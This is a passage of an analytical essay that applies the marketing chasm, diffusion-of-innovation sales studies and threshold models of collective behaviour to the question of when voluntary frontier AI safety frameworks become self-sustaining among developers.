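# Does the marketing chasm explain when an AI safety standard becomes self-sustaining?

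## The chasm model and how it could apply to AI safety standards

The marketing chasm is a supposed gap in the spread of a new product. A small group of enthusiasts buys it early and sales look healthy, but the far larger group of cautious buyers fails to follow. Two consultants named the gap in 1989, and Geoffrey Moore's book *Crossing the Chasm* (1991) made it one of the best-known ideas in technology marketing.

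AI safety now raises a similar question. Since 2023, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have adopted safety policies that are voluntary standards, meaning stated sets of practices that a developer can adopt or drop without breaking a law. More companies followed, often at the urging of governments and outside researchers. A standard is self-sustaining if its adoption holds steady or grows after that pressure ends. The chasm model offers one account of how a standard might become self-sustaining and where its adoption might stall.

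### Rogers's five groups

The chasm model amends an older theory that Everett Rogers, a rural sociologist, set out in *Diffusion of Innovations* in 1962, building on research into how Iowa farmers took up hybrid seed corn. Rogers sorted the members of a community into five groups by how early they adopt something new. *A model for ‘reverse innovation’ in health care* describes his innovators as people who tolerate risk and have the money to absorb failures. Early adopters choose more carefully, and their peers listen to them. The early majority tends to follow the early adopters. Moore keeps the five groups but renames most of them.

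| Rogers's group | Share of the population | Running total | Moore's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | 2.5% | Technology enthusiasts |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | 16% | Visionaries |
| Early majority | 34% | 50% | Pragmatists |
| Late majority | 34% | 84% | Conservatives |
| Laggards | 16% | 100% | Laggards |

The percentages come from a bell curve, the idealised shape of the number of new adopters plotted against time. Strategic Management Insight's *Diffusion of Innovation Theory Explained* points out that Rogers's cuts fall roughly at standard deviations from the average adoption date. Innovators adopt more than two standard deviations before the average, early adopters between two and one before it, and the early majority within one before it. Any diffusion that runs to completion along such a curve will yield these shares, whatever the adopters are like, so the shares don't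 show whether one group is harder to win than the group before it.

Adding up the adopters over time turns the bell curve into a smooth S-curve. Total adoption rises slowly at first, climbs steeply while the early and late majorities adopt, and flattens when only the laggards remain.

### A gap after the early adopters

According to High Tech Strategies' *Crossing the Chasm Summary*, Lee James and Warren Schirtzinger identified the chasm while working in the Pacific Northwest for Regis McKenna, Inc., a technology marketing consultancy. They noticed that high-tech products often drew great interest and then stalled between early adopters and the early majority. The summary says that Moore, a colleague in California, was already writing a book called *High Tech Marketing, Changes in the Game* and renamed it after learning of the chasm. High Tech Strategies is Schirtzinger's own firm, so its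 account of who had the idea deserves some caution. In the interview in Floodgate's *Why Geoffrey Moore's Crossing the Chasm is a must-read*, Moore describes a shared realisation at Regis McKenna that startups with "phenomenal" beginnings kept dropping out of sight.

For AI, the evidence behind the chasm model matters more than the dispute over who deserves credit for it. Both versions start from consultants' impressions of their clients, and neither includes sales figures. Rogers himself denied that there is a sharp break between neighbouring groups of adopters.

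Moore explains the gap by whom buyers trust. In thoughtbot's *Geoffrey A. Moore, “Crossing the Chasm”*, he says that enthusiasts and visionaries look to themselves for guidance. Enthusiasts want to find out how the technology works. Visionaries have substantial budgets and expect to leap ahead of their competitors, so they forgive bugs, pay extra to be first, and would like the seller to stay away from their rivals. Pragmatists have a job to get done, and a new technology puts that job at risk, so they talk to their peers before they buy. They don't count visionaries as peers. In the Floodgate interview, Moore imagines a pragmatist concluding "That person's crazy" about the seller's favourite customer.

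Will Patrick's *Crossing the Chasm* reproduces a passage from Moore's book in which Moore calls the seller's problem a "catch-22". Members of the early majority won't buy without references, and only other members of the early majority can serve as those references. Moore also compares the situation to a junior high school dance, with everyone waiting for someone else to start. Hiring more salespeople doesn't help, because the seller lacks an early-majority customer who can serve as a reference.

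Taken literally, the circle would rule out any crossing, but Moore allows an exception for the "pragmatist in pain". This is a cautious buyer with a broken process who has tried the ordinary remedies and will now take a risk if the seller solves the entire problem. Early customers fill in a product's missing parts themselves, but pragmatists want what Moore calls the whole product, with everything they need to make it work. His favourite case is the Apple Macintosh, which most offices ignored in favour of IBM machines. Corporate graphics departments were still making presentations on 35-millimetre slides, which they had to redo after every late change. The Macintosh, together with Adobe's PostScript and the layout program PageMaker, fixed that problem, and the departments bought it almost at once.

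Moore wants the first segment to be narrow so that word of mouth can spread. In a passage of the book quoted in Fortune's *Why Geoffrey Moore believed in monolithic markets* (2011), he argues that no company can afford to pay for every contact with every customer, so each must rely on word of mouth, which travels best where customers already consult one another. Ten satisfied buyers in the same trade will hear about each other, but they may never do so if each works in a different trade. Casado (2019), in *‘Crossing the Chasm’, in Practice*, relays Moore's three conditions for a crossing: a use case that creates demand, a whole product that serves it, and a community that spreads the word.

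After that, the seller moves from the first use to adjacent ones, and at some point the pragmatists' caution starts to help the product. Visionaries want something their competitors lack, but Moore told thoughtbot that pragmatists are happy to buy what a competitor has already bought. Once a product looks like the emerging norm in an industry, not buying it becomes the risky choice, and the buyers who held back all want it at once.

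### Where the model stops

Moore limits the model to business customers making slow, considered purchases that several people must agree on. Facebook did not have to cross a chasm to win its users, because each of them decided alone and had little to lose by joining.

Schirtzinger narrows the chasm model further. For *Chasm Crossing Confusion*, he read 250 of the most visited web pages about the chasm and judged that 90% of them contained at least one error. He argues that a product faces a chasm only if it is costly or risky and requires new learning or new behaviour. A refinement of something familiar starts out in the mainstream, so it meets no chasm. He also says that the adoption curve describes one application of a technology at a time, not the technology as a whole, and that people and companies have no fixed place on it. His example is a neighbour who adopted electric cars early but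 refused the COVID vaccine.

Public policy is the condition most relevant to AI. Schirtzinger writes that government programmes can lower perceived risk so much that mainstream customers adopt earlier than they otherwise would, and groups no longer adopt in the usual order. In solar power, the standard example, many of the first buyers were practical people acting on ethical grounds or taking a subsidy. According to High Tech Strategies, these buyers differed so much that a recommendation from one kind of early buyer could put off another kind.

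### From products to safety frameworks

No published study appears to have tested the chasm model on AI safety standards, so applying it to them is an extension. *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) reviews diffusion models of AI, including one fitted to more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but these models cover the use of AI, not rules for its safety. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studies voluntary safety efforts and draws lessons from the history of aviation and nuclear power. Outside AI, *Introduction of safety and quality standards for private health care providers* applied Rogers's theory to standards in part of Bosnia and Herzegovina, which provides at least a precedent for treating a standard as the innovation that spreads.

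In the AI version, the adopter is a frontier developer. Under Schirtzinger's rule about single applications, what it adopts must be more specific than "AI safety". The best candidate is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy for how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the core of such a policy as an "if-then" structure. If tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, the developer must add safeguards, and it may release the model or train it further only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

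OpenAI's framework, for example, sets a "High" threshold at models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches this threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first one that September.

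Nobody sells safety frameworks, but governments, METR and others promote them, so these bodies are the closest equivalent to Moore's vendor. Adopting a framework takes staff time, testing and security work, and in the worst case means delaying or cancelling a model. A useful reference for a developer considering this would be another developer of similar size and outlook that has taken several models through its own framework and can say what that required. A pragmatist developer could easily see Anthropic as a visionary whose experience is a poor guide for other companies.

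Safety policies even come with a rudimentary whole product. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its index of the published policies, METR points developers to example frameworks it has drafted and offers to talk with any laboratory that is considering a policy. *Building Trust* (2024) argues for this kind of help more generally, noting that free certificates and simple tools did much to spread encryption on the web and that mature safety tools might do the same for AI safety. But it also notes that making a model safer may mean holding back what it can do, whereas encrypting a website does not make the website worse.

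Other parts of the chasm model fit safety standards poorly. A visionary pays for an advantage over rivals, preferably an exclusive one, but any rival can read and copy a published safety policy. A framework's novelty also varies from company to company. Writing the procedure down is close to a refinement for a laboratory that already tests its models for dangerous abilities, and on Schirtzinger's terms a refinement has no chasm to cross. A laboratory that has never done such tests would need new staff and would have a new reason to postpone a launch.

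### Three depths of adoption

A customer has either bought a computer or not, but a developer adopting a safety standard can sign it, publish a plan and implement it, and can stop after any of these steps. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, separate the steps fairly clearly. The companies signed a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised to adhere to their commitments and to be open about how they were carrying them out, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

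The location of the gap seems to depend on whether one counts signing, publishing a framework or implementing it. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, making twenty signers. METR lists twelve published frameworks and eight signers without one that addresses severe risks, although IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for on-device AI. Implementation is much harder to count. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the policies of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median. The number of published frameworks could therefore follow an S-curve while practice inside the companies barely changed.

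### What the model predicts

If voluntary safety standards spread as Moore's products do, three things should be visible.

1. Adoption stalls after the first few developers. Rogers's 16% mark falls at about three companies out of twenty, so a long pause should follow roughly the third. With so few companies, the date of a single summit could create such a pause or hide one. A pause would also have a competing explanation. A safety framework is a preventive innovation, which *Healthy Food as a New Technology* defines, after Rogers, as an idea that people adopt now to make some unwanted event less likely later. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, held that these spread slowly in part because their rewards come late, and that argument needs no gap between groups.

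2. Later developers distrust the first adopters as references. Of the three predictions this one belongs most distinctively to Moore, and it is the best guard against mistaking ordinary slowness for a chasm. Supporting evidence would be a hesitant company that dismissed Anthropic's policy as the product of unusual beliefs, then moved when a competitor more like itself did. If late adopters openly borrow from the earliest frameworks, the prediction fails, however long they took.

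3. Once enough pragmatists are in, adoption grows without pushing. Moore told thoughtbot that everything after the first foothold in the mainstream could happen "organically". For a safety standard, that means new developers publish frameworks, and existing ones keep to theirs, after governments and campaigners have turned to other things. The number of adopters at which this begins is the critical mass. Growth under a law that demands it would not count, and neither would a lengthening list of signers whose promises were getting weaker.

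## Consumer product sales and the evidence for a chasm

Moore's first prediction is that sales stall after the early adopters. Marketing scholars have tested his ideas against sales records since the 1990s, mostly for household appliances and electronics, and their results support part of the chasm model. New products very often slump after a good start, but the slump usually comes later than Moore's account implies, and distrust between groups of buyers is at most one of several causes.

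### Rogers's objection

In the fifth edition of his book, Rogers denied that neighbouring groups are sharply divided. In a passage that Schirtzinger quotes, he wrote that past research gave no support to the idea of a chasm and that innovativeness is "a continuous variable", though he granted that the groups differ in important ways.

Some of this follows from the definitions in *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003). Rogers measures innovativeness by how early someone adopts, and he treats labels such as "late majority" as shorthand. Adoption dates form a continuous scale, and dividing it into five categories doesn't create gaps in it. Moore could accept all of that, because his claim is about why people buy, and two firms that buy a month apart can have quite different reasons.

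The factual part of the objection is harder to answer. Rogers says the S-curve usually takes off at about 10 to 20% adoption, when people start to hear about the innovation from others they know. Moore's chasm, at 16%, falls inside that range, so Moore predicts a stall where Rogers predicts acceleration. The Iowa seed-corn study supports Rogers. About 10% of the 259 farmers had adopted hybrid corn by 1933, after five years. By 1936, 40% had adopted it, and by 1941 all but two had.

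Rogers's book also contains a case that looks much like a chasm. A health worker in Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of 200 families, spent two years urging households to boil their drinking water and persuaded eleven. Rogers thinks she worked with the wrong women. The neighbours saw one of them as sickly and another as an outsider, so they didn't take either as a model. Local custom also reserved boiled water for the ill, which would have hurt any campaign. Rogers and Moore therefore both believe that unconvincing early adopters can stop an innovation from spreading, but they disagree about whether this tends to happen at one point on the adoption curve.

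### Moore's personality types and laser printers

In 1993 Hewlett-Packard wanted to know whether Moore's types could help it sell printers, and the University of Michigan's business school took on the research. In *Profiling Technology Diffusion Categories*, Taylor, Moore and Amonsen (1994) compared two ways of predicting how early a small business would buy a laser printer. (This Moore is Eric Moore, not the author of the chasm book.) They held seven focus groups with 57 people from small firms, most of whom they found through warranty cards. They assigned each firm to an adopter group based on the printer it had bought. Buyers of the first LaserJet counted as innovators, buyers of the LaserJet II as early adopters, and buyers of two later models as the early and late majority respectively. Firms that still had only dot-matrix or daisy-wheel printers counted as laggards.

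The researchers then coded what each participant had said and compared two models of adoption. The personality model represented Moore's types with two variables, attitude to risk and the importance of computers to the business. The benefits-and-price model used the importance of print quality, the importance of productivity and sensitivity to price. The benefits-and-price model put 41 of the 57 participants (72%) in the right group, compared with 32 (56%) for the personality model. The personality model as a whole did not predict adoption to a statistically significant degree, although participants who were more willing to take risks tended to buy earlier.

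Taylor and colleagues concluded that if there is a chasm, it is the mass market's demand for greater benefits at a lower price. A seller could close such a gap by improving the printer or making it cheaper, without finding better customer references.

The study is too small to settle much, and it was presented as exploratory work before a larger survey. Its design may also have made price look more important than it was. The early majority was defined as buyers of a slower printer that many shops sold for about $1,000, when its predecessor had cost just over $1,600. People who had chosen the cheaper printer were likely to talk about price in any case. None of the five variables measured whom the buyers had consulted, which is the core of Moore's explanation.

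### How often sales slump

Much larger studies have looked for a saddle, a deep and lasting drop in a new product's yearly sales after takeoff, usually followed by a recovery. In *Getting a Grip on the Saddle* (2011), Chandrasekaran and Tellis collected yearly sales from 1950 to 2008 for ten products in 19 countries, mostly in Western Europe. The products were six kitchen and laundry appliances, plus personal computers, video recorders, video cameras and DVD players. They counted a slump as a saddle if it lasted at least two years and sales fell at least 10% below the earlier peak. They counted a recovery when sales passed that peak again.

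Sales had taken off in 156 product-country pairs, such as microwave ovens in Britain, and a saddle followed in 148 of them. On average, the saddle began nine years after takeoff, when market penetration was about 30%. Sales fell an average of 29% below their peak and took an average of eight years to regain it. They recovered in 120 cases before the data ended. Sales of DVD players, the newest product, had recovered in only one of the ten countries where they had slumped.

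| Average | Information and entertainment | Kitchen and laundry |
|---|---|---|
| Years from takeoff to saddle | 6.8 | 10.3 |
| Market penetration when the saddle began | 26% | 33% |
| Lowest sales, compared with the peak | 32% lower | 28% lower |
| Years until sales passed the old peak | 6.6 | 8.5 |

In an earlier American study, Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002) found saddles in a third to a half of 32 consumer electronics products, depending on how deep a fall they counted as a saddle.

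These figures confirm that early success often gives way to a long slump. But refrigerator sales also slumped in all 14 countries with usable data, and few people would consider refrigerators a risky technology that only visionaries would buy. If nearly every product slumps, a slump is weak evidence that cautious buyers distrusted the enthusiasts.

The sample may also hide the worst chasms. Chandrasekaran and Tellis deliberately left out products that never took off, so that they wouldn't confuse a temporary slump with failure. They also combined the sales of all brands. The startups that Moore remembers disappearing would be missing from such data, either because their whole product category failed or because a competitor's sales made up for the sales they lost.

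### Recessions, new technology and chasms

Chandrasekaran and Tellis tested three of the possible reasons for a fall in sales. Buyers might have less money during a recession, or they might be waiting for a better version of the product. Or the early buyers might have run out before the later ones were ready, which is the chasm explanation. Chandrasekaran and Tellis estimated how much each of these changed the chance that a saddle would begin in a given year.

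The researchers measured recessions with GDP and technological change with patents, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. Nobody had recorded who talked to whom about products such as video cameras in the 19 countries, so they measured the chasm indirectly. They reasoned that the boundary between a product's early and late buyers should fall at a similar penetration in every country. For each country, they took the average penetration at which the product's saddle had begun in the other countries, then checked whether a saddle became more likely as the country's own penetration approached that average.

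For information and entertainment products, the estimates imply that being ten percentage points further from the usual level cut the yearly risk of a saddle by about 28%. Economic contractions made no clear difference to the risk for these products. For kitchen and laundry products, a contraction more than doubled the risk, while distance from the usual level had no significant effect. Technological change raised the risk for both kinds of product.

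The researchers suggest that early and late buyers differ more in electronics than in washing machines. That would fit Schirtzinger's rule that only products that require buyers to learn something new or change their behaviour face a chasm.

But the contrast between the two kinds of product depends partly on the method of analysis. The chasm effect for electronics held up in all the alternative versions, though sometimes weakly. An effect for kitchen and laundry products also appeared in two of them, one with a looser definition of a saddle and one with a simpler treatment of time. A bigger worry is that the stand-in gives the location of a chasm without any direct observation of a break in communication, as Chandrasekaran and Tellis acknowledge. Anything else that made sales peak at a similar level in each country would produce the same result. For example, most households that could afford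 a video camera may have bought one by that point. The safest reading is that electronics sales tend to slump at a characteristic penetration, and that distrust between groups is one possible explanation.

### Two markets in one sales curve

Goldenberg, Libai and Muller explain how poor communication could produce a saddle. They divide buyers into an early market and a main market that rarely talk to each other. Early-market sales rise, peak and then decline as fewer people are left who haven't bought. If the main market had been hearing about the product all along, its purchases would make up for this decline. But it has heard little, so its sales take off only after the early market has peaked. In their explanation, total sales dip in between without anyone turning against the product.

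The point at which the dip occurs also varies. Chandrasekaran and Tellis cite Muller and Yogev (2006), who found that main-market buyers come to outnumber early-market buyers at a penetration between 3% and 33%, depending on the product.

*New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators* (Van den Bulte and Joshi, 2006) expresses a similar idea in two equations, one for influential buyers and one for imitators. Imitators may copy influentials but don't affect them.

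Influentials: h₁ = p₁ + q₁F₁

Imitators: h₂ = p₂ + q₂[wF₁ + (1 − w)F₂]

- h₁ and h₂ are the adoption rates. Each gives the rate, per period, at which members of the group who have not yet adopted do so.
- F₁ and F₂ are the shares of each group that have already adopted, from 0 to 1.
- p₁ and p₂ measure the tendency to adopt regardless of what anyone else has done, because of the product's appeal or the seller's efforts.
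- q₁ and q₂ measure how strongly each group responds to earlier adoptions.
- w, also between 0 and 1, is the weight that imitators give to influentials. The rest of their attention, 1 − w, goes to fellow imitators.

A chasm in Moore's sense is a very low w. In the strictest form of his catch-22, w and p₂ are both zero, so imitators respond only to other imitators, and since none has adopted, none ever will. His "pragmatist in pain", who buys without the usual references, corresponds to a p₂ slightly above zero. Van den Bulte and Joshi point out that Moore wavered on the value of w. In a 1995 book he advised sellers to satisfy visionaries so that they could serve as references for pragmatists, but on the next page he wrote that visionaries make poor references for pragmatists.

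A small calculation shows how much w matters. Suppose that 90% of the influentials have adopted and none of the imitators have, so F₁ = 0.9 and F₂ = 0. Let q₂ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0. If imitators give influentials a weight of only 1%, their adoption rate is

h₂ = 0.4 × (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0) = 0.0036,

or about four imitators in every thousand per period. If the weight is 25%, the rate is

h₂ = 0.4 × (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0) = 0.09,

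or ninety in every thousand. The product and the number of enthusiasts are the same in both cases, but the second market moves 25 times as fast.

### Why a dip can end without a new product

Moore holds that a seller escapes the chasm by completing the product for one narrow group of pragmatists. Under the equations, a seller can also escape if the share of imitators who have adopted grows, even with the numbers from the example unchanged.

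| Imitators who have adopted | Adoption rate if w = 0.01 | Adoption rate if w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0036 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.0432 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.1224 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.2016 | 0.24 |

In the low-trust market, the first 10% of imitators to adopt raise the adoption rate twelvefold because they serve as the references the others were waiting for. Each new adopter then brings in more. By the time half the imitators have adopted, adoption is almost as fast as in the other market, even though neither the product nor anyone's opinion of the influentials has changed.

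Van den Bulte and Joshi plot a full adoption curve for a market of this kind. Influentials make up 15% of eventual buyers and adopt independently of one another, with p₁ = 0.25, and the imitators have the values from the low-trust example. Solving the equations with these numbers gives a total adoption rate that starts at 3.75% of the market per period, falls to about 2% between the fourth and fifth periods, and later rises above 8%. A manager who redesigned the product at the bottom of that dip would probably credit the redesign with the recovery.

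They acknowledge that if the two groups want different things from a product, the seller does have to change it before the second group will buy. A sales curve alone can't show which kind of dip a seller is in.

Van den Bulte and Joshi fitted the model to 33 sets of adoption data, including 19 music CDs, five high-technology products and the antibiotic tetracycline. Researchers had tracked tetracycline's adoption by 125 Midwestern doctors in the 1950s, and Van den Bulte and Joshi offer it as a product that reached its later adopters without changing. But the doctors didn't adopt in Moore's order. The model classed about 81% of them as influentials, who in this case decided independently. By the eleventh month, all the imitators had adopted but a quarter of the doctors had not, so the last to adopt were independent-minded doctors who were slow. Wharton's online journal, Knowledge at Wharton,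 quotes Van den Bulte as saying "we were surprised" by the mathematical result that influentials can regain importance late in the process.

The two-group model fitted the sales of tetracycline, the CDs and the high-technology products better than three standard alternatives did. The researchers had expected to find two groups in these cases. But a fourth alternative, in which independence and susceptibility to influence vary smoothly from buyer to buyer, much as Rogers described, did about as well on everything except tetracycline. Most of the sales figures that fit a market split in two therefore also fit a continuum.

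The high-technology series give little support to Moore's 16% mark either. Two of the five, home computers and CT scanners in small hospitals, showed a visible dip, but the model's estimated share of influentials among eventual adopters was 65% and 60% respectively, well above 16%.

### From thousands of buyers to twenty developers

A saddle is a fall in new purchases, but households keep the washing machines they already own. In Chandrasekaran and Tellis's data, average penetration rose from about 30% when saddles began to 41% when sales recovered. The two-group equations rule out any fall in ownership, because F₁ and F₂ can only rise. A year in which no new developer publishes a safety framework could be a saddle, but these models don't cover a developer that weakens or drops its framework.

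If adoption among the twenty signers of the Seoul commitments followed the pattern in the sales data, the average saddle would start at about the sixth adopter, three later than Moore's chasm. The standard deviation of penetration at the start of a saddle was 24 percentage points, so one standard deviation either side of the average covers roughly the first company to the eleventh. A pause almost anywhere in the first half of the process would fit the sales evidence, which makes a pause alone weak support for a chasm.

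Adoption curves become unreliable with so few adopters. In the low-trust example, the three influential developers have all adopted and the seventeen imitators have not, so the expected pace is about one new adoption every fifteen periods. Once a single imitator adopts, for whatever reason, the expected pace rises to roughly one every two periods. Such accidents average out into a smooth curve in a market of thousands, but among twenty developers one board's decision could determine whether the standard stalls for a long time or spreads rapidly. The statistical definition of a saddle also stops working, since a drop from four new frameworks in one year to three in the next is already a fall of 25%.

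Outside events can also create a dip. When internet providers started operating in France in 1996, many people signed up at once, fewer did so in 1997, and growth resumed in 1998. Van den Bulte and Joshi consider the 1996 figure unusually high because university users who already relied on the internet at work could finally get it at home, and they all signed up together. A summit deadline could similarly cause many safety frameworks to appear at once.

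For these reasons, we can't tell from a count of frameworks by date whether developers copy one another. Van den Bulte and Joshi similarly argue that a company needs data on individual buyers to learn whether imitation drives sales of its product. Such data is easier to collect on AI developers than on buyers of video recorders, because there are far fewer developers. One analyst can read twenty companies' safety policies and trace what each took from the others.

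In the two-group model's worked example, winning over the last tenth of the influentials raises the imitators' adoption rate only from 0.0036 to 0.004. Raising the weight that imitators give to influentials from 1% to 25% takes it to 0.09. Van den Bulte told Knowledge at Wharton that such an increase had a "rather dramatic" effect on the forecasts. If safety frameworks spread this way, governments and groups such as METR would gain little from recruiting one more enthusiastic laboratory, and much more from getting the existing ones to publish costs, delays and staffing figures that a sceptical competitor would believe.

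## When adoption of a costly safety practice sustains itself

Sales models assume that people who want a product will buy it. A household that buys a microwave oven benefits from it whatever the neighbours do. But a frontier developer can be convinced that a safety practice works and still prefer that its rivals carry it out. The developer bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to the public and to other AI companies, which would also suffer if its model caused a disaster. The practice may also be a minor expense or a ruinous one, depending on whether competitors have adopted it.

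Free riding means gaining from others' restraint without practising it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes a fictional example in which two AI companies negotiate a joint standard against misuse. If only one company enforces the standard, its risky but lucrative customers move to the other, which also benefits when its rival prevents misuse.

### Hockey helmets and the hump

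In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) worked out when choices like this sustain themselves. He starts with a *Newsweek* report on ice hockey, written after the Boston player Teddy Green suffered a brain injury from a stick. Players still went without helmets. One admitted that this was foolish but said he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He said that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind.

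Schelling asks how the payoff from each option changes as more people choose it. In a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. A large enough group of cooperators can still do better than if nobody cooperated, but each member would gain by leaving. Whalers who respect a catch limit, for example, leave more whales for those who ignore it. Such restraint needs a contract, a law or some other enforcement.

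Other choices have two stable outcomes. People are better off cooperating only if enough others do, so universal cooperation and universal refusal can both last. If everyone is refusing, they need a push to get what Schelling calls "over the hump", but afterwards nobody has a reason to go back. The critical mass is the number of cooperators needed to make cooperating the better choice.

### A standard with a tipping point

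Suppose that 20 identical developers are deciding whether to adopt a safety practice. Compared with staying out, adopting gives each of them

net gain = 0.5k − 5.75 + s

- k is the number of other developers that have adopted.
- s is the strength of outside pressure, for example from governments or campaigners.

The numbers are purely illustrative. A developer that adopts alone and without pressure loses 5.75. Each other adopter improves the result by 0.5, perhaps because adopters share test methods or because customers start to expect the practice. Developers join or stay if the net gain is above zero, and otherwise they stay out or leave. (The two-group sales equations had no way for adopters to leave.)

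Without pressure, s is zero:

| Adopters | Adopter's gain from staying | Outsider's gain from joining | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.25 | −0.75 | Adoption unravels |
| 11 | −0.75 | −0.25 | Adoption unravels |
| 12 | −0.25 | 0.25 | It could go either way |
| 13 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Adoption spreads to all 20 |
| 20 | 3.75 | – | Adoption holds |

With 13 adopters, each has 12 fellow adopters and gains 0.5 × 12 − 5.75 = 0.25 by staying. The seven outsiders would each gain more by joining, so they join too. With 11 adopters, each loses 0.75 by staying. Each departure increases the loss for those who remain, so eventually everyone leaves. At 12, the outcome depends on whether an outsider joins before an adopter leaves.

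With added pressure of s = 3, eight adopters are enough to bring in all 20 developers, because each of the eight gains 0.75 by staying and each outsider would gain 1.25 by joining. Seven would be just enough. Once all 20 have adopted, the pressure can end, and each developer still gains 3.75 by staying. But if the pressure ends when only ten have adopted, each of the ten loses 1.25 by staying, and adoption falls to zero.

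The same pressure would fail if only five developers had adopted when it began, because each would still lose 0.75 by keeping the practice. A developer would adopt alone only if the pressure exceeded 5.75. Companies can avoid this problem by adopting together. If signing had meant implementing, the sixteen companies that accepted the Seoul commitments at one summit would have immediately passed this example's critical mass of 13.

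Schelling also points out that a population can be too small for adoption to sustain itself. Under the same formula, if the industry had only 12 developers, each could have at most 11 fellow adopters and would lose 0.25 even if all of them adopted, so the practice could never last without pressure. This assumes the benefit depends on the number of adopters. If it depended on their share of the industry, a smaller industry could still have a tipping point.

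### A standard without one

Restraint by some developers can also make racing more profitable for the rest. If eight companies delay their models, a ninth that carries on can pick up customers from all of them. The net gain from adopting might then be

net gain = 4.25 − 0.5k

The first adopter gains 4.25, perhaps from customers who will pay more for a careful supplier. Each additional adopter lowers the gain by 0.5. When nine have adopted, each gains 0.25 by staying, while a tenth would lose 0.25 by joining, so adoption settles at nine of 20 and returns there if a developer joins or leaves. Pressure of s = 3 would raise adoption to 15, but it would fall back to nine when the pressure ended. Adoption would fall back to nine even after a campaign that brought in all 20, because there is no tipping point.

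The eleven outsiders stay out because they benefit from doing so, and they benefit partly because the other nine have adopted. On a chart, this would look much like Moore's chasm, but the outsiders aren't waiting for a more convincing reference customer.

### When developers differ

Both examples assume all developers are alike. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter let people differ in their thresholds, meaning the number or share of others who must act before a person will. He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person with threshold 1. The two of them set off the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

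Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The instigator still breaks a window, but nobody will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter expects newspapers to describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and "a demented troublemaker" in the second.

Twenty developers with thresholds from 0 to 19 would behave the same way. If a new chief executive raised one company's threshold from 1 to 2, the standard would stop at one adopter. An observer might conclude that nineteen companies had rejected it, although one more adoption would bring in the other eighteen.

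Chance can also stop a practice from spreading. Granovetter calculates that if crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, just over half will produce one rioter or none. For groups of 20, with 20 equally common thresholds, the same calculation gives about 49%. So a standard could spread through one industry and fail in another even if both drew their companies from the same population.

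The process also runs backwards. Suppose all 20 developers have adopted, and the one with a threshold of 5 quits for good. The developer with a threshold of 19 now sees only 18 other adopters, so it leaves too. Then the developer with a threshold of 18 leaves, and developers keep leaving until five remain. Granovetter calls this a "reverse bandwagon".

The threshold model has two limits that matter here. First, developers can be reacting mostly to a summit deadline rather than to each other, just as people who open umbrellas at the start of a shower are mostly reacting to the rain. Second, thresholds work only if people can see what others have done. Granovetter notes that some people may hold back because earlier adopters have kept their choice private. Anyone can count published frameworks, but a developer that would implement its framework once ten companies had implemented theirs cannot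 easily tell when the tenth has done so.

### Which safety practices can tip

Common test methods, shared incident reports and published frameworks probably resemble the example with a tipping point. A test method becomes more useful as more companies report results in the same form, and customers are more likely to notice a missing framework when most companies have one. Delaying a model or turning away risky customers looks more like the example that settles at nine, since competitors can take the business.

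A frontier safety framework combines both kinds of practice. Publishing a framework may become self-sustaining while developers still have good reason to avoid the delays the framework requires. Several early adopters seem to have seen this problem, because they wrote clauses about their rivals into their policies.

Holding back an AI model could also have a tipping point if companies feared a shared disaster enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, restraint can last but constant racing can't. At intermediate levels of risk, either can last, as in an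 industry with a tipping point.

The range in which both outcomes are possible depends on other factors besides the risk. Faster safety research and greater weight on future profits favour restraint. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slowing frontier development. Their model shows that self-interested firms could restrain themselves without a law, though it covers only two firms.

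Some experimental evidence suggests that people match their rivals' restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and had a higher immediate payoff, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

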